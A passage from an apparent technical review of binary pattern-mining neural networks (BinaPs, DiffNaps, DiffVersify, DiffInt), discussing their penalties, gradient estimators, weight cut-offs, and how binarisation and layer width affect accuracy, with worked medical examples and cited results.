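The penalty on long patterns is the square of the sum of each unit's weights. If all weights are 1, a pattern of three features has a penalty of 9 and a pattern of nine has a penalty of 81. A tenth feature would add another 19. Squaring also favors splitting long patterns, because one pattern of ten features has a penalty of 100, while two patterns of five have a combined penalty of 50.

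In the printed formula, this penalty applies once to the whole dataset, while the gain from including a feature grows with the number of rows on which the unit fires. If *q* is 50% and the density is 25%, each of these rows adds 0.25 to the gain. The gain from a tenth feature then offsets its added penalty only if the unit fires on at least 76 rows. Rare patterns should therefore appear shorter than common ones, even if their true lengths are equal.

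The other penalty pulls each weight towards the nearer of 0 and 1. For a weight *w* below 0.5 it is *κw* + *λ*′*w*², where the constants *κ* and *λ*′ set its strength. For a weight above 0.5, the distance to 1 replaces *w* in the formula. The penalty's graph is shaped like a W. If both constants are 1, the penalty is 0 at weights of 0 and 1, 0.11 at 0.1 and 0.9, 0.65 at 0.45, and 0.75 at the peak at 0.5. Walter and colleagues raise the constants after each pass through the data, so weights can move fairly freely at first but have to settle later. They apply the same penalty to the class weights, which therefore also drift towards 0 or 1, although the network never rounds them during training.

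Both penalties could shrink a unit until it never fires. If all its weights are below 1/*m*, it draws less than one feature on average, but it needs two to fire. Walter and colleagues therefore subtract 1/*m* from every weight before computing the penalties, and switch off the length penalty for units whose weights add up to less than 1.

### Gradients and step functions

The program updates each weight using the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. It computes the gradient by multiplying the slopes of all the operations between the weight and the loss. But a pattern unit outputs 0 for every count below its threshold and 1 for every count above it, so its slope is undefined at the jump and 0 everywhere else. A single slope of 0 makes the whole gradient 0. *Hamming Encoder* (2023), a method for finding short subsequences that distinguish classes, notes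 that turning continuous weights into binary ones causes the same problem.

The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which computes outputs with the step function but treats the step's slope as 1 when computing gradients. *Generative Energy-Based Modeling of Binary Data with Hypernetworks* (2026), for example, uses it to train a binary autoencoder for images.

There is a good argument for using a slope of 1 for random rounding. A weight of 0.45 becomes 1 in 45% of draws, so the average draw is 0.45, and raising the weight by 0.01 raises the average by the same amount. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) gives this justification for networks that compress data. The argument also applies to the random weights in BinaPs and DiffNaps, but not to the firing of the units, which is deterministic once the weights are drawn. For the units, the estimator is only a rule of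 thumb. If a unit needs five features to fire, going from one feature to two doesn't change its output, but the estimator still uses a slope of 1.

Some designers replace the step with a smooth curve, which gives real gradients but allows a unit to be partly on. *Neural-based classification rule learning for sequential data* (2023) does this for the weights of a rule learner. Diop and Plantevit do it for the edges of their intervals, so a value exactly on the edge counts as half inside.

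The gradient also reaches the pattern layer's weights through the decoder, which shares them. There, a change to a weight affects the reconstruction without passing through a unit's threshold. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014) used this to train an autoencoder whose thresholds blocked the gradient entirely. Its encoder and decoder shared their weights, so changes to the decoder also changed the encoder.

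### Why inactive units need a gate

The plain straight-through estimator has a flaw that matters for pattern units. For example, two units might both have a threshold of two, in data with 5% ones. The pattern drawn for unit U is {fever, cough, fatigue}, and the pattern drawn for unit V is {fever, rash, fatigue}. If a patient has only fever and a rash, unit V matches two features and fires, so the decoder returns fever, rash and fatigue, where fatigue is a false 1. Unit U matches only fever and stays at 0.

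The program now works backwards. The decoder's output for fatigue was too high, so every unit with some weight on fatigue gets a signal to lower its output. The penalty for a false 1 is 0.05, so the signal is -0.05 times the unit's continuous weight for fatigue. If that weight is 0.8 in both units, each gets a signal of -0.04. This is right for V, which caused the error, but U gets the same signal even though it did not fire.

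With the plain estimator, the signal passes through U's threshold to its weights for the features the patient has, fever and rash. U's weight for fever falls, even though fever belongs in U's pattern and this patient is no evidence against that. One such update does little harm, but most units are inactive on most rows, so errors made elsewhere would keep lowering their weights.

Fischer and Vreeken therefore add a gate that depends on whether the unit fired:

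| | Signal to raise the output | Signal to lower the output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fired | changes weights and bias | changes weights and bias |
| Unit did not fire | changes weights only | has no effect |

With the gate, U ignores the false fatigue and V still gets its correction.

Inactive units must still receive signals to raise the output so they can learn features that no pattern covers yet. Suppose the next patient has fever and fatigue, but this time U draws only {fever, cough} and does not fire. If no other unit fires either, the decoder misses both symptoms. With continuous weights of 0.9 for fever and 0.8 for fatigue, U gets a signal of 0.95 × (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 1.6. Its weights for both symptoms rise, making it more likely to fire on such patients in future.

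Under the rule in the bottom row of the table, a unit's bias changes only on data rows where the unit fires. As a side effect, a unit whose threshold is too high for every data row can't have it lowered and can recover only by taking on more features. DiffNaps uses the same gate. Fischer and Vreeken argue for it convincingly, but they report no experiment that compares training with and without it.

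### From weights to feature lists

After training, Walter and colleagues replace the random draws with fixed cut-offs, so that each unit has a single pattern to read. A feature belongs to a unit's pattern if its continuous weight is above the first cut-off, and they drop units left without features. A pattern is listed for a class if its weight for that class is above the second cut-off.

The suggested way to choose both cut-offs is a grid search. The analyst builds the thresholded network for many pairs of values and keeps the pair whose network has the lowest reconstruction and classification error. This is better than a fixed cut-off of 0.5 because the analyst measures error on the network that the reader will see. But all units share one cut-off, so a value that suits most units can still ruin a few.

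The earlier unit has weights of 0.95 for fever, 0.9 for cough and 0.45 for fatigue. With a cut-off of 0.5, its extracted pattern is {fever, cough}, which omits fatigue even though it was part of the pattern in 45% of training steps. With a cut-off of 0.4, the extracted pattern includes fatigue, which then looks as important as fever.

The choice of cut-off also changes when the unit fires. Suppose its threshold is two and a patient has fever and fatigue but no cough. During training, the unit fired on this patient whenever it drew both symptoms, which happened in 0.95 × 0.45 = 43% of steps. After extraction, it never fires on this patient if the cut-off is 0.5 and always fires if the cut-off is 0.4. The read-out learned its class weights while the unit fired on this patient only some of the time.

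A cut-off can leave a unit with no listed features. If a unit has ten features with weights of 0.45, it draws 4.5 of them per step on average, and at least two in 98% of steps. The unit may fire often and contribute a lot to the predictions, but a cut-off of 0.5 lists none of its features. A cut-off of 0.4 lists all ten, a combination that the unit draws in only 0.03% of steps.

The W-shaped penalty exists to make such cases rare. If training has pushed almost every weight close to 0 or 1, any cut-off in the middle gives nearly the same lists. BinaPs has no such penalty, and there the cut-off matters more. Fischer and Vreeken's description of the algorithm rounds the weights at 0.5, but according to their appendix they used a cut-off of 0.2 in the experiments. At 0.2, a feature that the unit drew in a quarter of steps appears on the list next to features that it drew every time. Printing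 the continuous weight beside each feature would let readers tell them apart. (DiffVersify groups patterns that occur together into longer ones before it lists them.)

The cut-off for the class weights can change predictions too. In the flu and dengue example, pattern A has a weight of 0.9 for flu and 0.2 for dengue, and pattern C has 0.5 for flu and 0.6 for dengue. The patient with fever, cough and fatigue has both patterns, and the original weights give a 65% probability of flu. With a cut-off of 0.4, A counts for flu and C counts for both diseases, which raises the probability of flu to 73%. With a cut-off of 0.55, C counts only for dengue, so the two diseases are tied.

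### Reconstruction against classification

The network needs patterns that account for many 1s to keep the reconstruction error in the loss low, whether or not those patterns differ between the classes. Lowering the classification error requires patterns that do differ between the classes, even if they account for few 1s.

In the artificial data that Walter and colleagues use, the patterns that matter most for reconstruction are not the ones that identify the class. Each row contains three patterns typical of its class, with about ten features each, and two patterns common to all classes. When the data have 5,000 features in total, the common patterns have about 88 features each. They make up roughly 85% of the planted 1s but don't help distinguish the classes, so a network trained only to reconstruct is likely to find them first.

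Training only to classify has the opposite drawback, because it can produce patterns that combine symptoms that never occurred together. Suppose the patient with fever, cough and fatigue, whom the example network diagnosed with flu, in fact has dengue. Pattern B, {rash, joint pain}, counts towards dengue, so the classification error sends it a signal of +0.45*λ*. B did not fire, but the gate lets positive signals through, so B's weights for fever, cough and fatigue rise. After enough patients like this one, B would fire on them and help to predict dengue. Its list would then include fever, cough and fatigue alongside rash and joint pain, although none of these patients had all five symptoms.

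The reconstruction error works against this. Whenever B fires on such a patient, the decoder adds a rash and joint pain that the patient doesn't have. At a density of 5%, these two false 1s send B a signal of about -0.1. The classification error now sends +0.33*λ*, since the diagnosis has already improved. On this patient, the classification signal is therefore stronger if *λ* is above 0.3. The value of *λ* affects both the network's accuracy and whether the features in its patterns occur together or merely predict the class.

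Chataing and colleagues ran DiffNaps and BinaPs, which is trained without a classification error, on the same data. The table gives three of their measures. The match score compares the extracted patterns with the planted ones and is 1 if they are identical. Coverage is the share of rows that contain at least one extracted pattern. Purity is the share of rows containing a pattern that belong to the most common class among them, averaged over all patterns. Each cell lists BinaPs first and DiffNaps second.

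| Data | Match with planted patterns | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, varying number of features | 0.24 / 0.89 | 100% / 95% | 0.71 / 0.90 |
| Artificial, varying number of classes | 0.52 / 0.59 | 100% / 79% | 0.53 / 0.83 |
| Artificial, added 1s | 0.09 / 0.65 | 100% / 73% | 0.73 / 0.90 |
| Artificial, deleted 1s | 0.07 / 0.50 | 99% / 38% | 0.70 / 0.88 |
| Heart disease, 2 classes | – | 87% / 66% | 0.54 / 0.77 |
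| Symptoms, 41 diseases | – | 79% / 99% | 0.98 / 0.13 |

In the first five rows, DiffNaps finds patterns that are more typical of one class and cover fewer cases than those BinaPs finds. Adding a classification error should have this effect, because patterns that all classes share lose their value and some cases end up without any pattern. The last row shows the opposite, with DiffNaps returning about 3,700 patterns for the 41 diseases, many of them shared by several diseases, and BinaPs returning 125 that nearly always belonged to just one.

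The comparison is weak evidence at best, because DiffNaps also adds the two penalties, and any of the changes could explain the difference. BinaPs may still have succeeded at its own task despite its low match scores, because the score appears to count only the class-specific patterns as correct. In Fischer and Vreeken's tests, which had no classes, BinaPs recovered nearly all the planted patterns once it had a few thousand rows.

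A clean test would train the same network with different values of *λ* and record, for each, the accuracy, the coverage and how well the extracted patterns match the planted ones. Walter and colleagues give their rule for choosing *λ* but no results for other values. Chataing and colleagues released scripts for five experiments, which vary the number of features, the number of classes and the two kinds of noise, and run the method on real data, but none varies *λ*. Walter and colleagues have also published their code and data, so the test would be easy to run.

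It would also answer a question about accuracy. The reconstruction error does not limit which rules the network can represent, but it can steer training away from the most accurate one. Any accuracy lost this way is due to optimisation, and a designer could recover some of it by raising *λ*, though this might make the patterns worse.

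## What rounding weights, activations and inputs to 0 and 1 does to accuracy

A pattern network can lose accuracy to rounding before, during and after training. Before training, the analyst turns measurements into 0s and 1s, which limits what the network can express because no later step can restore the information removed. During training, the pattern layer uses only 0s and 1s for its weights and outputs. This further limits what the network can represent and can also reduce accuracy by making optimisation harder. After training, the analyst rounds the continuous weights one last time to produce the lists for the reader, which can reduce accuracy again.

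### Weights and activations

The dengue definition from earlier, fever plus at least two of six other signs, shows how binary weights limit what a single unit can express. A unit with real weights could give fever a weight of 5 and each other sign a weight of 1, and fire when the total reaches 7. Fever and two signs reach 7, while all six signs without fever reach only 6. With weights of 0 and 1, the same rule takes 15 units. A network with 15 units available for the rule loses no accuracy, but one with fewer has to approximate it.

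Binary activations discard information about how closely an input matches a pattern, even though a patient with all nine of a pattern's features may be much more likely to have the disease than a patient with only five.

*Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, by Veit Elser and Manish Krishan Lal, compares both kinds of rounding on a task with a known solution. The networks had to learn randomly generated circuits from examples of their inputs and outputs. Each circuit turns 32 bits into 32 other bits in five layers. Each node either copies one bit from the layer below or outputs the majority of three, and about half of the connections invert their bit. The table gives the percentage of output bits that four networks got right on new inputs. Here, binary means -1 or +1. ReLU is an activation that outputs 0 for a negative total and the total itself for a positive one, and tanh is a smooth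 curve from -1 to 1.

| Weights | Activations | 128 examples | 256 examples | 384 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Binary | 69.2 | 72.5 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| Real | Continuous (tanh) | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 78.6 |
| Binary | Continuous (ReLU) | 69.5 | 68.9 | 66.8 | 71.5 |
| Binary | Binary | 66.3 | 67.6 | 66.6 | 66.4 |

Of the two networks with real weights, the one with binary activations scored 3.5 points lower than the tanh network with 128 training examples, about the same with 256 and 6 points higher with 512. It probably helped that the values inside the circuit are also binary. The two networks with binary weights hardly improved with extra data and finished well behind. They did not fit their training examples either. The one with ReLU activations got between 72% and 87% of the training bits right, while the tanh network got all of them.

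Elser and Lal caution that the fully binary network may have failed because training went badly or because it could not represent the circuit. Both are plausible. The network's weights are never 0, so a unit that needs the majority of three inputs must also add up the other 29, each with the same weight. The step function in every hidden layer also makes gradients unreliable.

The cause is clearer for the network with real weights and binary activations. It could represent the circuit exactly by setting all but three weights in each unit to 0. Elser and Lal estimate that about 132 examples contain enough information to identify the circuit, so optimisation, rather than a shortage of data, explains the network's 15-point shortfall at 512 examples.

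Their own training method, which uses no gradients, shows that a binary network can learn this task. The program searches for weights and activations that satisfy every unit on every example at once. Each unit must reach its decision by a wide margin, which in practice leaves it with at most three inputs that matter. Trained on about 256 examples, the networks got nearly all test bits right. The task suits the method because the data come from circuits of exactly the kind it searches for, and the four rival networks had only one run for each amount of data. Even so, the result shows that binary values alone do not rule out high accuracy, provided that units can ignore most of their inputs and training can find the inputs that matter.

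Pattern units can ignore inputs, but BinaPs and DiffNaps still train them with gradients. Another of Elser and Lal's experiments is relevant to how strictly such training should enforce a restriction. The task was to predict the next state of a ring of 16 cells, each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so three inputs per unit are enough to represent the rule. When the program kept only each unit's three largest weights after every training step, the network got 55% of test bits right with 160 examples, where guessing gets 50%. When the program instead penalised having many sizeable weights, the network got 100%. It first fitted the examples regardless of the penalty, and learned the simple rule only later.

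This supports Walter and colleagues' decision to strengthen their W-shaped penalty gradually, but only weakly, because the same soft penalty did not solve the majority circuits.

### Binary activations in image networks

Binary activations appear to do worse on images. In *CRISP*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on five image datasets. Both had the same layers and binary weights, but one had continuous activations and the other had binary ones. Binary activations lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on handwritten digits (MNIST), 2 points on Japanese characters (KMNIST), 6 on clothing (FMNIST), 22 on house numbers (SVHN) and 26 on colour photographs of objects (CIFAR10).

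These networks round their activations at ten layers in a row, so whatever one layer discards is missing from all the later ones. A pattern network rounds them only once, so it should lose less. The increase from digits to photographs still suggests that the loss depends on the data. A binary activation is enough if only the presence or absence of a pattern matters. Otherwise the network needs more units to record how strongly the pattern is present.

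### The read-out

With continuous weights, one strong pattern can count for more than two weak ones. For example, a pattern with a weight of 0.9 for flu outweighs two patterns with weights of 0.4 each for dengue. If the weights are only 0 or 1, the read-out can only count patterns, so the two weak ones may outweigh the strong one.

Walter and colleagues cite three papers on compressing image networks as evidence that rounding the last layer hurts performance. In *Bridging the Accuracy Gap for 2-bit Quantized Neural Networks (QNN)*, Choi, Chuang and colleagues (2018) allowed only four values for each weight and activation and got 55.0% accuracy on a large image benchmark, compared with 55.1% without rounding. But they left the first and last layers unrounded, so this result doesn't measure the effect of rounding the last layer. *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) also describes an image network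 whose final steps stay unrounded. *Bi-Real Net* (2018) adds shortcuts between layers and a better training procedure to make 1-bit networks more accurate.

*PACT* (2018), a paper by the same group as Choi's paper, tests this more directly, though Walter and colleagues do not cite it. It compares networks with and without rounding in the first and last layers. Accuracy drops noticeably when the rounding is coarse, but only slightly with 8 bits, which allow 256 values. Leaving both layers unrounded had become common practice by the time of *Vertical Layering of Quantized Neural Networks for Heterogeneous Inference* (2022).

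A binary read-out can still work well. Both of Chan and colleagues' networks have binary weights in the output layer, and the one with continuous activations gets 91% on CIFAR10. Counting the votes of 256 hidden units may be precise enough. Chan and colleagues did not train a version with a continuous output layer, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, the binary output weights lose.

Rounding the DiffNaps read-out during training would restrict it and make training harder, but the reader would see the same network that was trained. Rounding it afterwards avoids this difficulty but changes the trained network. An analyst can avoid both problems by predicting with the continuous weights and using the rounded ones only to sort patterns into lists. This preserves accuracy, but the lists no longer describe exactly how the network classifies.

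### Rebuilding a hidden layer from clauses

*CRISP* is a method for inspecting a binary network after training. Chan and colleagues' networks have 256 units in the last hidden layer. For each unit, they trained a separate Tsetlin machine, made up of 50 clauses that a person can read, to predict from the pixels whether the unit is on or off. They then fed the predicted values into the network's original output layer and counted how many images it still classified correctly.

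They ran this test on the network with binary activations for three of the five image sets. The table gives the network's accuracy when it uses the continuous totals of the hidden units, only the signs of those totals, or the values predicted by the clauses. The last column gives the share of hidden values that the clauses predicted correctly. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Continuous totals | Signs only | Clauses | Hidden values correct |
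|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.98 | 98.98 | 84.68 | 84.31 |
| FMNIST | 87.83 | 87.83 | 78.41 | 85.10 |
| KMNIST | 96.93 | 96.93 | 58.80 | 73.71 |
| SVHN | 73.10 | – | – | 73.12 |
| CIFAR10 | 65.39 | – | – | 70.99 |

Replacing the totals with their signs did not change accuracy, and could not have, because the output layer takes the sign of each input anyway. In general, rounding part of a trained network does not reduce accuracy if the network already computed with the rounded values during training. In DiffNaps, this partly applies to the pattern layer, which always computed with weights of 0 or 1. Rounding the read-out can still reduce accuracy, because it never used rounded weights in training.

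All of the loss therefore comes from the clauses. For a typical KMNIST image, the clauses get about 67 of the 256 hidden values wrong, and accuracy on KMNIST falls by 38 points. For MNIST they get about 40 wrong, and accuracy falls by 14 points. Each wrong value shifts the scores of all ten classes. The percentages in the last column are less impressive than they look, because always guessing a unit's more common value would be right 61% to 74% of the time, depending on the image set.

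More clauses might help, as might longer training, since Chan and colleagues gave each machine only five passes through the data. But the hidden units combine evidence from across the image through many layers, and 50 clauses about single pixels may not be able to express that. Someone who inspects the KMNIST network through these clauses is studying a model that classifies 59% of images correctly, compared with 97% for the network.

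### Turning numbers into bits

Suppose body temperatures in a dataset range from 36 to 40 °C, and one patient's is 37.2 °C. The simplest code uses one threshold at the middle of the range, 38 °C, and gives this patient a 0. A *thermometer code* uses several evenly spaced thresholds and has one bit per threshold, which is 1 if the temperature is at or above that threshold. A *quartile code* uses three thresholds that divide the patients into four equal groups. If most patients have no fever, these thresholds might be 36.2, 36.8 and 38 °C.

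| Code | Thresholds (°C) | Bits for 37.2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 38 | 0 |
| Thermometer, 4 bits | 37, 38, 39 | 1000 |
| Quartile, 1 bit | 36.8 (the median) | 1 |
| Quartile, 4 bits | 36.2, 36.8, 38 | 1100 |

The fourth bit of the longer codes is always 0 under Chan and colleagues' formulas, so four bits encode only three thresholds.

With one threshold at 38 °C, a patient with 36.5 °C and a patient with 37.9 °C look identical, and no network can treat them differently. More thresholds reduce this expressive cost, but they also give training more features to search through. Chan and colleagues compared the codes by how well clauses could predict the hidden values on two image sets:

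| Code | Bits | SVHN | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1 | 86.0% | 92.1% |
| Thermometer | 1 | 85.7% | 92.0% |
| Thermometer | 2 | 80.0% | 91.5% |
| Thermometer | 4 | 83.8% | 91.5% |
| Quartile | 1 | 87.5% | 92.1% |
| Quartile | 2 | 84.1% | 91.4% |
| Quartile | 4 | 83.0% | 91.5% |

Longer codes did slightly worse, even though they contain at least as much information. The clearest example is the two-bit thermometer code. Its first bit is the same as in the one-bit code and its second is always 0, so it adds no information, yet its result on SVHN was almost 6 points lower. The drop must come from training, either because the useless column interfered or because results vary a lot between runs. The one-threshold code and the one-bit thermometer code are identical, and their results differ by 0.3 points, but each code was run only once, so it is hard to say how large chance differences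 can get.

The comparison measures how well clauses imitate a network, not how well they classify, so it doesn't show that one bit is enough for numerical data. The earlier experiment used an eight-bit thermometer code and predicted only 73% and 71% of the hidden values on these two sets. The code may not be the only difference between the experiments, since Chan and colleagues had to retrain the CIFAR10 network.

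Longer codes also let a pattern unit fire on a single measurement. Anyone whose temperature has reached 38 °C has also reached 37 °C, so a unit with these two features and a threshold of two fires on temperature alone, despite the rule that no pattern unit can fire on a single feature. Some of the autoencoder's units may end up describing such pairs, which occur together only because one feature implies the other. Patterns also cannot contain negated features, so a pattern can require a temperature of at least 37 °C but cannot require one below 38 °C unless the analyst adds columns for upper limits.

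### Learning the ranges

DiffInt learns a range for each feature during training, so thresholds don't have to be chosen beforehand. Each unit stores the centre and half-width of its range for each feature, and gradients adjust both. Because the edges are soft, a range that ends at 38 °C in the temperature example still counts 38.2 °C as 27% inside and 38.6 °C as 5%. Describing the range as "up to 38 °C" therefore slightly simplifies what the unit computes.

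Diop and Plantevit trained DiffInt to reconstruct normal records and used the reconstruction error to measure how unusual a new record is. They compared it with 22 other detectors on 48 datasets and ranked all 23 methods by AUC on each dataset. DiffInt had the best average rank, 4.1, ahead of LUNAR (6.0) and an ordinary autoencoder (7.4). The differences between DiffInt and the next six methods were not statistically significant.

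The comparison favours DiffInt in two ways. DiffInt trained only on normal records, while 19 of its rivals trained on data that also contained anomalies. When Diop and Plantevit added 5% anomalies to DiffInt's training data on seven small datasets, its average AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.75. They also gave a method the worst possible rank on any dataset where it failed to finish, which helps methods that always finished, such as DiffInt.

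They reanalysed the results to check both points. Among the four methods that trained only on normal records, DiffInt's average rank was 1.7 and the autoencoder's was 2.5. On the 39 datasets where every method finished, DiffInt still ranked ahead of LUNAR, but only by 3.6 to 4.0 in a field of 20. The comparison with the autoencoder is the fairer one, and it suggests that a hidden layer of readable ranges need not cost accuracy in this task. (The decoder behind that layer is still opaque.)

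None of this measures how much accuracy is lost by making inputs binary, because no version of DiffInt with binary inputs was tested. Diop and Plantevit did compare DiffInt's reconstruction error with that of BinaPs, but only as a sanity check. DiffInt's error was much lower, for example 0.07 against 0.30 on a diabetes dataset, but BinaPs can output only 0s and 1s, so it could not have reproduced a value in between. A proper test would train the same network twice, once with learned ranges and once with thresholds fixed in advance.

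### Whether binary weights make a network readable

Rounding may cost accuracy without making the network readable. Fischer and Vreeken failed to find patterns in ordinary -1/+1 networks, but they mention this only as a preliminary experiment. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, examined the question in more detail with small transformers, the type of network behind language models.

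The task was to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Earlier researchers had found that a transformer with ordinary weights solves it by turning each number into an angle, adding the angles and reading off the result. Li hoped that a network with weights of -1 and +1 might find a simpler procedure with discrete steps. The binary network instead showed the same periodic signals as the ordinary one, but with more noise, which made it harder to interpret. A ternary network, whose weights can also be 0, fell in between.

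Li did not round the first and last layers, because the network would not train when they were binary. This is further evidence that rounding the outer layers makes training harder, at least for transformers. Leaving the first layer continuous also weakens the main finding a little, since some of the periodic signals were in that layer. However, the signals also appeared in the network's outputs, which depend on the rounded layers too. Li did not establish exactly which procedure the networks used, and studied only this one task.

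The readable networks have few inputs per unit. Elser and Lal trained one to multiply two numbers between 0 and 3 in binary notation, and it became a circuit of nine logic gates, one more than the minimum. Anyone can check its parts. For example, the last bit of the product is 1 only if both factors end in 1, because a product is odd only if both factors are odd. Weight-sparse transformers use the same principle, with most weights forced to 0 during training. Li's ternary network could also set weights to 0, but its training did not limit each unit to a few inputs.

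## What the number of pattern units does to accuracy

Rounding limits what each pattern unit can express, and the number of units, or width, limits how much the whole layer can pass on to the read-out. Each unit outputs 0 or 1, so a layer of *h* units can produce at most 2ʰ different lists of 0s and 1s, called *codes*. The read-out receives only the code, so two patients with the same code always get the same diagnosis, however much their symptoms differ.

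### How a narrow layer forces errors

Suppose a network has two units, A for {fever, cough} and B for {rash, joint pain}, and each fires only if both features are present. It has to diagnose these 100 patients:

| Patients | Symptoms | Disease | Code from A and B | Code from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | fever, cough | flu | 10 | 100 |
| 30 | rash, joint pain | dengue | 01 | 010 |
| 20 | fever, cough, headache | dengue | 10 | 101 |

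The 50 flu patients and the 20 dengue patients with a headache share the code 10. The read-out must give all 70 the same diagnosis, so it misdiagnoses at least 20 of them, whatever its weights are. A third unit, C for {fever, headache}, gives the 20 dengue patients their own code. If A then adds 0.5 to flu, and B and C each add 1 to dengue, the network diagnoses all 100 patients correctly.

In general, if *n*(*c*, *k*) is the number of rows with code *c* and class *k*, the accuracy on *n* rows is at most

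(1/*n*) Σ max *n*(*c*, *k*)

where the sum runs over all codes and the maximum is over the classes. With A and B, the limit is (50 + 30)/100 = 80%. Adding a unit can split a group of rows that share a code but can't merge two groups, so the limit never falls as the layer gets wider. The read-out may stay below the limit because it only adds up weights. If two patterns each favour flu over dengue, for example, a patient with both can't get a diagnosis of dengue unless a third pattern is present.

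In *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks*, Leblanc and Germain (2022) proved a similar limit for networks that predict numbers. If two houses with the same code sold for $200,000 and $300,000, the best single prediction is $250,000, which is $50,000 off for both. Later layers can't reduce this error because they receive only the code.

The example also has a solution with two units, in which B is replaced by a unit D for {fever, headache, rash, joint pain} that fires on any two of its features. D fires on all 50 dengue patients, 30 of them because of rash and joint pain and 20 because of fever and headache. It does not fire on the flu patients, because fever is the only one of these symptoms they have. The network again classifies every patient correctly, but no patient has all four of D's symptoms. A narrow network can keep its accuracy by merging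 unrelated findings into one pattern, but this makes the pattern harder for the reader to understand. The reconstruction error discourages such mixed patterns.

It is usually much harder to find a small set of units whose patterns describe the data than to get enough codes. Telling 41 diseases apart takes at least six units, because five have only 32 codes. Eight units have 256 codes, enough in principle to give each of the 222 breast tissue samples its own.

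### Why the smallest width is hard to find

Fischer and Vreeken proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest width that still gives the lowest possible reconstruction error. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the data.

The proof turns the data into a graph. Here is a small table of invented patients:

| Patient | Fever | Cough | Rash | Joint pain |
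|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table can be represented as a graph with a dot for each patient and each symptom, and a line from a patient to a symptom for every 1. The graph is *bipartite* because lines run only between patients and symptoms. A pattern and the patients who have it form a complete block, in which a line joins every patient to every symptom. A set of patterns reconstructs the table perfectly only if its blocks cover every line. The smallest sufficient width is therefore the smallest number of blocks that cover the graph, and computer scientists already knew that this number is NP-hard to find.

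In this table, two blocks are enough: {fever, cough} for patients 1 to 3 and {rash, joint pain} for patients 2 to 4. One block is too few, because a block with patient 1's fever and patient 4's rash would also give patient 1 a rash. But a search that always takes the largest block would start with all four symptoms for patients 2 and 3, which covers eight of the twelve 1s, and would then need two more blocks for the remaining four 1s.

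The proof has a small gap because it allows blocks with a single symptom, while BinaPs units need at least two. Listing every column twice closes the gap, since every block can then include both copies of its columns and the smallest number of blocks stays the same.

The theorem applies only to reconstruction. A classifier may need fewer units, since it does not have to represent what the classes have in common, and the theorem does not cover how hard it is to find that smaller number. The theorem also concerns the exact minimum on the hardest data, so a reasonable width may still be easy to find on ordinary data.

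### Starting with too many units

In practice, Fischer and Vreeken start with far more units than necessary and let training empty the surplus ones. They used one unit per feature on three real datasets, and 1,000 units on the two with the most features.

| Data | Rows | Features | Units at the start | Patterns at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA amplification | 2,458 | 391 | 391 | 131 |
| Traffic accidents | 340,183 | 468 | 468 | 78 |
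| Grocery orders (Instacart) | 2,704,831 | 1,235 | 1,235 | 328 |
| Clicks on a news site (Kosarak) | 990,002 | 41,270 | 1,000 | 302 |
| Human genomes | 2,504 | 226,623 | 1,000 | 42 |

Between 4% and 34% of the units ended up with a pattern, although nothing in the BinaPs loss penalises the number of patterns. The reconstruction error probably explains this. When other units already reconstruct a 1, there is no missed 1 to raise a surplus unit's weights, but any false 1s the unit causes still lower them. Its weights fall towards 1/*m*, the minimum BinaPs allows, where *m* is the number of features. They end up below the cut-off of 0.2, which leaves the unit's feature list empty.

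Fischer and Vreeken call the resulting number of patterns almost optimal. This is hard to check on real data because nobody knows the optimum. Asso, an older method that factorises the data table, found 134 patterns in the DNA data, close to BinaPs's 131, but 133 in the accident data, where BinaPs found 78. On artificial data, where the true number is known, BinaPs recovered the planted patterns well even after Fischer and Vreeken flipped 5% of the entries.

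Chataing and colleagues got a much worse result on artificial data with longer patterns. In their tests that varied the noise or the number of features, the data had at most 40 planted patterns, but BinaPs returned 203 to 370 on average. Training therefore does not always empty the surplus units, and a wide layer can return many spurious patterns.

### Narrower layers for classifiers

Walter and colleagues give different advice for DiffNaps, recommending fewer units than features when the data have many features. With fewer units, the network can get both errors low only if each pattern points clearly to one class and occurs in much of that class.

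For the breast tissue data, a layer with one unit for each of the 20,000 genes would have about 90 units per sample. It could give every sample its own patterns, which would predict the training samples perfectly but be useless for new patients. Widening a layer never reduces what it can represent, but it can lower held-out accuracy through this kind of overfitting.

If the data have few features, Walter and colleagues expect a small layer to underfit, meaning that it has too few patterns to describe even the training data. Extra units then help more than a bottleneck does. Walter and colleagues do not say exactly how many features it takes for this to change, but they report that DiffNaps does no better than other methods on data with up to about 100 features.

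Their advice is plausible but based only on reasoning. None of the papers that introduced BinaPs, DiffNaps and DiffVersify reports accuracy for different numbers of pattern units on the same data, so a designer can't learn from them how many points of accuracy, if any, a classifier would lose with half as many units.

### DiffVersify and the problem of too few patterns

A network can have many units and still return too few useful patterns. Chataing and colleagues ran DiffNaps on artificial data with 20 planted patterns, each typical of a class. DiffNaps found about 14 patterns on average when they added random 1s, and 10 when they deleted 1s. They attribute the shortfall to redundant patterns. A wide layer with many similar units produces few distinct codes, because similar units mostly fire together.

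DiffVersify makes two changes to DiffNaps. The first is the penalty on similar units, which Chataing and colleagues call coverage regularisation. It is the average of

(*wᵢ* · *wⱼ*) / (‖*wᵢ*‖ ‖*wⱼ*‖)

over all pairs of units *i* and *j*, where *wᵢ* is the list of unit *i*'s weights. Each term is the cosine from the earlier comparison of overlapping patterns.

In the printed loss, this penalty looks too weak to matter. It cannot exceed 1, and the formula does not multiply it by anything. At a density of 5%, one missed 1 in one row adds 0.95 to the loss, about as much as the penalty's entire range. Unless the program scales the penalty up, the errors summed over thousands of rows should far outweigh it.

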